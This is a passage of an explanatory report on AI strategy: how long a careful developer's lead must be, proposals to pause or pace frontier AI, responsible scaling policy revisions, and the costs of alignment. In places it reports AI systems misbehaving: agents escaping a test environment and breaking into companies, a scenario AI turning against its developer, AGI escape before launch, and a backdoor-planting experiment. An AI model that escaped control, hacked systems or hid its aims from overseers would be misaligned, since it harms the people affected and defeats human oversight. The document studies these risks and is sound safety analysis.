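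He predicted that alignment would receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risks appeared. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and also worried that even a large budget might buy little safety, because funders find it hard to tell which alignment research is useful or to separate it from spending meant to protect a company's reputation.

In his 2016 argument, Christiano allowed that his programme might fail. He wrote that if aligning prosaic AGI proved infeasible, developers could not catch up quickly on alignment after building it, and the world would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

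## The view that a lead should be won and then spent on safety

If alignment stays expensive, as Christiano acknowledged it might, competing developers will not adopt an alignment method just because one exists. Some writers who accept this still think a short delay could be enough. They want a responsible developer to work at the frontier, get some months ahead, and use those months for safety work when its systems become dangerous. They argue mainly that researchers should learn much more from a month with a nearly finished AGI than from a month of preparation years earlier.

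### What a careful leader would do

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years to reduce the risk before anyone else is likely to build such a system. It does not know how safe its AI is or how close its rivals are. Deploying the AI too early may cause a catastrophe, but waiting too long may let a less careful company cause one.

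Suppose Magma could finish in six months by taking no safety precautions, and its nearest rival will finish in 18. With Yudkowsky's minimum delay of 50%, Magma would finish a careful version in nine months and have nine more to use it before the rival finishes. This works only if Magma can work as a reckless developer would until the last six months and then add safety measures. If it has to redesign the system, as Soares feared, nine months is far too short.

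A careful leader might not have to solve the whole problem before its lead runs out. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which also calls its imaginary developer Magma, plans only until one of three outcomes is reached. Magma might automate AI development and safety work, so that its human researchers can retire. The leading developers might agree to pause, perhaps for more than four months. Or Magma might willingly let others overtake it. In the first outcome, AIs could do more safety research before the lead runs out, because they would work faster than people. But Magma would have to rely on those AIs for the research meant to show whether AIs can be trusted.

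*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a similar situation called "Plan C". It assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. The company decides when to pause and when to hand work over to AIs based on how safe its systems look at the time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected automated researchers to fit about ten years of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. He wanted the United States to be a year or two ahead of China at that point, rather than a month or two, so that it could give up part of its lead to work on alignment. At the speed he expected, a month of delay would mean giving up about ten months of progress at the ordinary rate, but the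 delay would come when the systems were changing fastest and needed the most checking.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much smaller lead. A fictional American company is only about two months ahead of a Chinese rival when it finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The American government helps it stay ahead during this work by giving it computing power from other American companies.

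The slowdown succeeds in the story, but that is no evidence that two months would be enough in reality. Kokotajlo does not recommend this last-minute pause by one developer, which he calls a "terrifying path" (80000_Hours, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*). He would prefer international agreements that governments can verify by tracking AI chips.

### Why the delay would come at the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for a late pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Under these assumptions,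 launching at once raises life expectancy unless the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone is above 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

Waiting is better still if safety work reduces the danger quickly enough. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe today, and *r* the continuous yearly rate at which that chance falls. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best time to wait, in years, is

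*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this gives zero or less, the model favours launching immediately. The formula gives these waits:

| Chance of catastrophe today | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When waiting is worthwhile, the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level, however high the risk was at the start. That level is about 19% if the yearly fall in risk is 10%, 3.4% if it is 50%, and 1% if it is 90%. If the developer waited longer, more people would die during the delay than the extra safety would be expected to save.

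A 19% chance of killing everyone is acceptable in the model partly because the calculation includes only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would wait longer, and Bostrom notes that he found in earlier work that even very long delays could be justified on that view.

In the formula, safety progress is steady, but Bostrom expects it to come in bursts. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly, and use it to help with the research. He imagines very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and then only slow fundamental research.

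Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and a developer can delay only once, for six months. If safety work before AGI removes a tenth of the risk each year, an early delay lowers it to about 19%. If work on the finished system can halve the risk in six months, a late delay lowers it to 10%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds that, under many of his assumptions, the best pause after reaching AGI lasts months or a small number of years. In some cases he would speed up development beforehand to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

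The conclusion depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes without measuring. Such a burst is plausible for faults that show up when researchers examine a system. It is much less plausible for the team Soares pictured, which can see its AI thinking about killing everyone but has no idea how to change the AI's goals. A pause would help that team only by giving it time to decide not to launch.

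The pause would also have to come before the AI could do serious harm from inside the laboratory. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes at launch, but an AGI might escape before then, or a thief might copy it. The leader would also have to save some months for the later peak in safety work that Cotton-Barratt expects.

Bostrom also considers how a developer would know when to stop waiting. In one version of his model, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%, and the chance that it fails a test equals its remaining risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four such tests out of five. The tests would expose a very dangerous system after a few attempts, but would barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected result, because the developer can launch early after a run of passes and keep working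 after a run of failures. Bostrom points out that this benefit disappears if the people in charge ignore the results.

He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, for example, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks today's leads amount to "a small number of months", and that it is unclear which developer is ahead.

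### How developers wrote the idea into policy

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI said it did not want late-stage AGI development to become a race without time for safety precautions.

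OpenAI's promise to stop competing could lengthen a leader's head start. If the leader were three months ahead of OpenAI and 12 months ahead of the next company, its lead would grow by nine months when OpenAI stopped competing. It would gain nothing if another company were also three months behind. OpenAI also has to judge whether the leader is value-aligned, and a company that wants to keep racing has a reason to decide that its rival is not.

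Anthropic began with a stricter rule. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training more powerful models temporarily if its safety procedures could not keep up. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the second version widened this exception, letting the company lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

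Before Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic started from strong protections and could weaken them if its competitors did not match them. According to Williams and Freund, it now starts from weaker protections and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* likewise reported that the promise to pause no longer applies when Anthropic believes it is not ahead.

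Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. MIRI's account of the race is similar, but Anthropic concludes that a careful company without a lead should keep going.

Later revisions have not restored the original promise. Anthropic's list of changes (2026) says that version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has separate commitments that depend on what competitors do. It also repeats that the company cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone.

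### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

A company that tries to get ahead so it can slow down later has to build more capable AI in the meantime. Its results may attract investors and alarm its rivals, who then work faster. It may also end up close behind the leader, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky included "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of useful work, but acknowledged that many of his readers assumed such projects did more harm than good.

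Suppose a careful company enters the race and wins a six-month lead, but the added competition brings AGI forward by a year for everyone. The world loses 12 months of early safety work and gains six months of late work. Entering the race then reduces overall risk only if a late month of work reduces it more than twice as much as an early one, and only if the company actually slows down. Bostrom's assumptions about safety progress could easily satisfy the first condition. Christiano's reasons for starting early count against it, because research that other developers can use remains useful whichever developer leads.

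Supporters can answer that rivals would race anyway, so one more careful company changes when AGI arrives very little and gives people who care about safety some influence when it does. Anthropic's argument for not falling behind rests on this claim. The argument is more convincing for an existing company than for someone deciding whether to found one, because a company that stops today cannot undo the acceleration it may already have caused. Neither side has a good estimate of how much one company brings AGI forward.

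Hurrying can also make a lead easier to steal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that security staff at leading companies assume Chinese spies are probably already inside and could take what they really wanted. He said the companies do not adopt the measures that might stop this, because doing so would slow them down.

### Whether the leader would spend it

The leader would have to give up revenue and prestige when its AI was most valuable, and the evidence of risk would probably be ambiguous. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes a large "grey zone" where a company cannot show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company tightened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that its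 AI would not help people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He allows that such a pause might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, and that a few developers far ahead of everyone else could slow down somewhat. But he does not want a company to commit in advance. He also rejects Yudkowsky's logistic success curve, on which modest improvements to a weak project achieve almost nothing. If modest improvements do help, a leader can do some good with whatever time it has.

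Some protections would take longer to build than any lead measured in months. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy would in effect have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers once the models reached certain abilities. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

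Critics of the new policy see it as evidence that a company will drop a burdensome promise as the time to keep it approaches. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and could change its mind about that too.

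Karnofsky replies that rigid promises can make a company less safe. They can tie up safety staff in work that no longer matters, and lead people to follow the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would stop, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

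Being honest about the condition does not make Anthropic more likely to act when the condition holds. The company can proceed by concluding that its lead is not clear, which will often be true and will be hard for outsiders to check. The new policy adds some oversight by requiring the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve the company's risk report when a decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the risk other developers already create. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

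If the evidence of danger was strong, a leader might persuade a competitor to halt as well, which would extend the pause. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to appear, neither would have much of a lead to use for safety work. Bostrom thinks they might still cooperate by suspending large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

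## The view that only a general slowdown or halt can supply the time

An agreement that slows every developer gives a careful project more time without requiring it to get further ahead. If the agreement postpones the rivals' AGI by *p* months, a lead *L* is long enough when

*L* + *p* > *d* + *u* + *k*

Suppose a project is six months ahead and needs 24 months for safety, six to use its AGI, and three to make up for leaks. Its rivals must then finish more than 27 months later than they otherwise would. If governments can go on preventing dangerous AGI after that, nobody needs a pivotal act, so the project doesn't need the six months to use its AGI, and the delay only has to exceed 21 months.

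### From a safe lead to a halt

In 2017 MIRI's writers described a project that might gain a lead of a year or two and use its AGI to stop everyone else. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that this was a view of what humanity probably needed to do, not MIRI's plan for itself.

By September 2021 Yudkowsky no longer saw how such a project could succeed. As one of his questioners summarized his view, the nearest competitor would be less than two years behind, and a team that could already build an unaligned AGI would need longer than that to build an aligned one. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind would get there first and that somebody else would follow within a year. If that was Anthropic, it might hold back too. But a year or so later the technology would start to reach Facebook's researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from each other. Even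 if the first three groups to get it kept their systems below a lethal level, he expected that the fourth would not.

At that time he had little hope for a general slowdown either. When someone suggested stirring up public fear of AGI research, he asked what purpose a delay of three months or two years would serve if everyone died at the end of it. He thought officials might take the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first.

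MIRI explained its change of mind in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Until recently, it had put more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because an international halt looked so difficult to enforce. Then its hope of a technical solution fell further, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Politicians and the public also took its warnings more seriously than it had predicted. In a March 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

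MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save anyone, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Because MIRI was choosing between poor chances, someone only slightly more hopeful about alignment research, or slightly less hopeful about treaties, could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

MIRI still expects, as it did in 2017, that alignment will take a long time and that somebody will build a lethal AGI unless somebody else prevents it. But it no longer thinks one project can get far enough ahead to use its lead to protect everyone. It now wants governments to provide the protection it once wanted from the first aligned AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise ask for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

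The amount of time called for has also grown well beyond a year or two. The halt MIRI (2024) proposed in its communications strategy would last until people understood AI drastically better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. MIRI rejected anything less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development.

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the halt to make people more intelligent, perhaps by running human minds on computers, before anyone returned to alignment. In support of this plan, MIRI's update adds that regulators would struggle to tell when alignment research had made it safe to build AGI again, but could more easily judge whether a project to enhance human intelligence had worked.

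A commenter on the update thought researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years, and perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, before Einstein did without it. A field can therefore advance suddenly after a long period of confusion, but the example doesn't help predict when. Another commenter, defending MIRI, conceded that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that alignment will come too late.

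MIRI also made the more modest request that governments and AI companies prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, international controls on computing power, and procedures they would need to halt dangerous work if they later decided to.

### The proposals of 2026

Two years later, many AI company employees asked for something similar. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at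 least two other companies.

Society "may need the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight, according to a passage from the letter quoted by Reece (2026), but the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it predicted that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

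Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that time had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The break-ins also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

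Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believed that if developers had "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger.

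That is about as long as the lead MIRI once wanted for a single project. Under Amodei's plan, however, every participating developer would get the extra time, so a careful company would not lose customers to less careful rivals.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom argues for a late pause for the same reason. MIRI, however, began calling for a halt in 2023. It saw no advantage in waiting for advanced systems because it doubts that anyone can learn enough from them in time.

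Amodei followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. He wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for laws to slow it. One proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that another would let regulators block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

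Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own plan for an international slowdown, estimated the delays these measures would cause in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimated that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company would continue. Lifland thought this last figure was slightly too low.

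These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and the first pair generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, the values fall well short of Amodei's year or two. Regulators could make up the difference by lengthening the wait or blocking unsafe models, but only if the law gave them those powers and they used them.

Lifland thinks a year or two would also be too short. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years, because developers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

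The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

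### Who agreed to slow down

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier", The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators.

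The US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation mattered most, were less welcoming. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also issued a voluntary accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to the use of outside evaluators in his plan. Neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

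Development also continued after the September endorsements. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The releases broke no promise, since Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, but they show that public support for pacing did not make releases rare.

### Whether the agreement would hold

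Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. But if each would gain even more by racing while the others slow down, and would lose most by slowing down alone, each has a reason to race whatever the others do.

This reasoning assumes that a company would benefit from racing alone. If its managers believed that the result would kill everyone, including them, they would have no reason to break the agreement. One participant in the 2021 conversation likewise argued to Yudkowsky that nobody really wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would happily build one because they expected it to be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world.

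MIRI's political strategy follows from that answer. MIRI predicts in its communications strategy that officials will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Amodei relies more on inspectors and legal penalties, which can restrain a company even if its managers think the danger is exaggerated.

Inspectors can help only if companies let them see enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Tech Trenches similarly complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders cannot confirm how long Anthropic's training run has been delayed because none of them saw the original date.

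Checking a foreign government would be harder still. MIRI's off switch depends on international controls over computing power, and MIRI said in its 2024 update that the difficulties of enforcing a halt were obvious. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic rules and international agreements, though more hopeful about domestic rules. It adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Such a change would help most if governments had already built the means of inspection that the July letter asked for.

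Amodei's main objection to a pause is that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down alone, a delay of a year or two would use up that lead. His plan therefore works only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because it cannot get enough chips. He supports tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, but export controls would have to delay Chinese developers by many months to preserve the American lead during such a slowdown.

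In reply, thezvi argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. He also points out that the objection applies to a pause by one country, not to one that binds everyone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer took part. If China refuses to negotiate, Lifland proposes that the United States resume development only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

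A pause could also make later development riskier. If governments ban large training runs for two years while the supply of computing power doubles every year, developers will have four times as much when the ban ends. They could then build much more capable systems in a single step, and lessons learned from weaker systems might no longer apply. Better algorithms would have a similar effect, since researchers could keep improving them in small experiments during the ban.

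How serious this is depends on the design of the pause. An indefinite halt has no fixed date after which everyone can rush ahead, and controls on computing power could limit the build-up. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow small experiments as well as large training runs. Amodei's waiting periods let progress continue in smaller steps, so less of it should build up, but they also provide much less time.

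## Whether the cost falls on time, performance or design

A general slowdown gives developers more time, which helps only if making a system safe takes longer. Yudkowsky's 50% figure refers to time, but Christiano's 10% referred to expense, and most machine-learning papers on the alignment tax report lower test scores. A developer can face one of these burdens without the others.

### Two lists of costs

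Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, distinguished three kinds of competitiveness in a 2020 post for AI Impacts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its best rival. It is cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it sooner than rival systems or not much later. Kokotajlo had the impression that people who called an AI system "competitive" usually meant its performance and sometimes its cost.

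Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, sorted the burdens of alignment into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is any ability that a model loses through alignment. A development tax is the extra effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release.

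The two lists overlap, but they sort some costs differently:

| What safety may cost | Kokotajlo's term | Leike's term |
|---|---|---|
| The finished system does its tasks less well | Performance | Performance tax |
| The system needs more computing power to run | Cost | Performance tax |
| Developers spend more money and effort on building it | Cost | Development tax |
| Aligning a pretrained model takes months | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
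| Finding a safe design takes years before training begins | Date | Development tax, as effort |

Leike counts the delay from when the pretrained model exists, while Yudkowsky counts it over the whole project. Suppose a careful team spends two years looking for a design it can align, then three months aligning the trained model. By Leike's measure, its time-to-deployment tax is three months, but it finishes 27 months behind a rival that skipped both steps.

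### What the percentages mean

Leike measures lost performance in money by asking how much extra computing power would restore it. If a developer has to run the aligned model twice on every task and keep the better answer, the computing bill doubles, which is a 100% tax. He also considers running the model four times on a tenth of all tasks, and calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. This counts all four runs, whereas the 100% figure counts only the extra run. Counting only the three extra runs, the tax is 30%, since ten tasks take 13 runs instead of ten.

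Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the competitors, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Christiano's more relaxed guess about how much society could tolerate assumed that developers would coordinate.

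A much larger tax may be tolerable when the AI is doing alignment research and has no customers to lose. Suppose that without a performance tax, this research would cost 1% of the budget for the next AI system. A 1,000% tax would add ten times that amount, for a total of 11%, which most developers could afford. But Leike warns that the taxes can compound if each generation of AI is less efficient than the one before. If the next generation needed 11 times as much computing power as this one for the same research, the research would cost 121% of the budget.

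If researchers need to find only one solution that works for every later system, the main question is whether people can fund the discovery before it is too late, and the percentage hardly matters. Leike thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable in that case. He still worried about time, because if alignment research fell behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause.

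Leike also gave figures from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. He roughly guessed that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, because the team had to collect prompts, sample answers and comparisons, train several models, and test the result, mostly in sequence. By 2022 OpenAI could do the same job in about three months by reusing data and code.

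Most of the cost did not depend on the size of the model. If OpenAI had spent the same amount aligning a model that cost ten times as much to develop, the share would have fallen to 0.5–2%. This resembles the falling overhead that Christiano hoped for. But Leike did not expect the savings in time to last, since more capable models will eventually need different techniques. The three-month figure shows how fast a team can repeat a method it already has, while Yudkowsky's careful project spends much of its time finding the method.

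### When alignment makes a model more useful

The tax can also be negative. Pretrained models are awkward to use because they continue a text instead of trying to help. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers to its users' prompts, they preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples in its prompt. Alignment training had made up for the model being about 135 times smaller, although Leike cautions that the comparison does not include the tax from content restrictions.

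Whether training on human feedback lowers a model's performance seems to depend on the model's size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which this training lowered the scores of models below about ten billion parameters, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples. Canale notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes from one family of models, and makes no claim about today's leading systems.

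A negative alignment tax gives developers a reason to adopt alignment methods, but it does not show that a safe AGI would arrive as early as an unsafe one. A reckless company will use the same methods. Suppose the reckless project needs 48 months and the careful one 72, and more helpful models save each project two months. They would then need 46 and 70 months, so the careful project would still be two years behind.

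The comparisons also measure only whether people like the answers, so they would miss an AI that behaved well only while it was weak.

An experiment by Canale gives a small example of a fault that is easy to remove once found. Canale planted a backdoor, a bad behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. A real AI's hidden aims may not resemble a planted backdoor. If they do, most of the work will be in finding them, and an estimate of the tax based only on the final round of training will leave that work out.

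### Designs that a careful project refuses

Neither list has a separate entry for the methods that a careful project cannot use, such as opaque networks in trusted parts of the system and open-ended self-improvement. Under the rules on Yudkowsky's 2017 page, the team must also rework any new optimisation method so that the whole system stays confined to limited tasks, and everyone must then examine it for ways it could go catastrophically wrong.

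Leike's performance tax leaves out capability lost through the choice of design, because he compares an aligned model with an unaligned version of the same model. A team that refuses to use opaque networks might build a transparent system half as capable as its rival's. If alignment training then did not reduce the system's performance, the performance tax would be zero despite that gap. Kokotajlo's definitions include the loss because he compares competing systems, but they do not show that the refusal caused it.

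A team that refuses to use a method can build a substitute, which takes time, or go without one, which lowers performance. Suppose a reckless project lets its AI redesign itself and gains some ability in three months, while careful programmers need 15 months to build the same ability by hand. Their refusal delays them by a year. They can avoid the delay by leaving the ability out and accepting lower performance, but only if the system can reach its goal without the ability. If AGI requires it, they have to build it eventually, and the project still takes longer.

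Sometimes a team can also make up for a less efficient design by buying more computing power. If it cannot afford to, it can wait for the cost to fall. Christiano observes that the cost of a given AI task tends to halve in about a year, so a design that needs twice the computing power becomes affordable roughly one year later, and one that needs four times as much roughly two years later, which equals Yudkowsky's minimum delay for a long project. A 10% overhead adds only about seven weeks. These estimates assume that the safer design benefits from the same improvements as its rival, which may not be true if most researchers work on the rival's kind of design.

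Some of the best evidence on the trade-offs of making models transparent comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of such a network connects to few others, so researchers can trace how it works. The circuit used to choose whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark had 12 components and nine connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

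Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of weights, sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. They call sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. Enlarging the networks improved the trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher also needed about a day to understand each of three circuits, which were chosen because they seemed simple. The team also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain the ordinary one, with promising early results. If that works at scale, a careful project could keep the efficient design and put the extra effort into inspection instead.

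The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still reports that this kind of training needs substantially more computing power, though it relies on the work by Gao's team. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Training that pushed a network's units too hard to act as clear-cut detectors left some of them giving the same output for every input. A change to the training restored both readability and quality, so part of the apparent loss from making models transparent may come from faults that researchers can fix. But these models had only 125 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 1,400 times as many, and each result came from a single training run.

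Today's reasoning models offer some transparency without a new design, because they write out intermediate steps that people can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that models which reason in a continuous internal code instead of words hide more of their thinking. A careful project might therefore avoid them. It would lose little performance by doing so while written reasoning works just as well, but would lose a lot if hidden reasoning became much better.

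### What safety training has cost in performance

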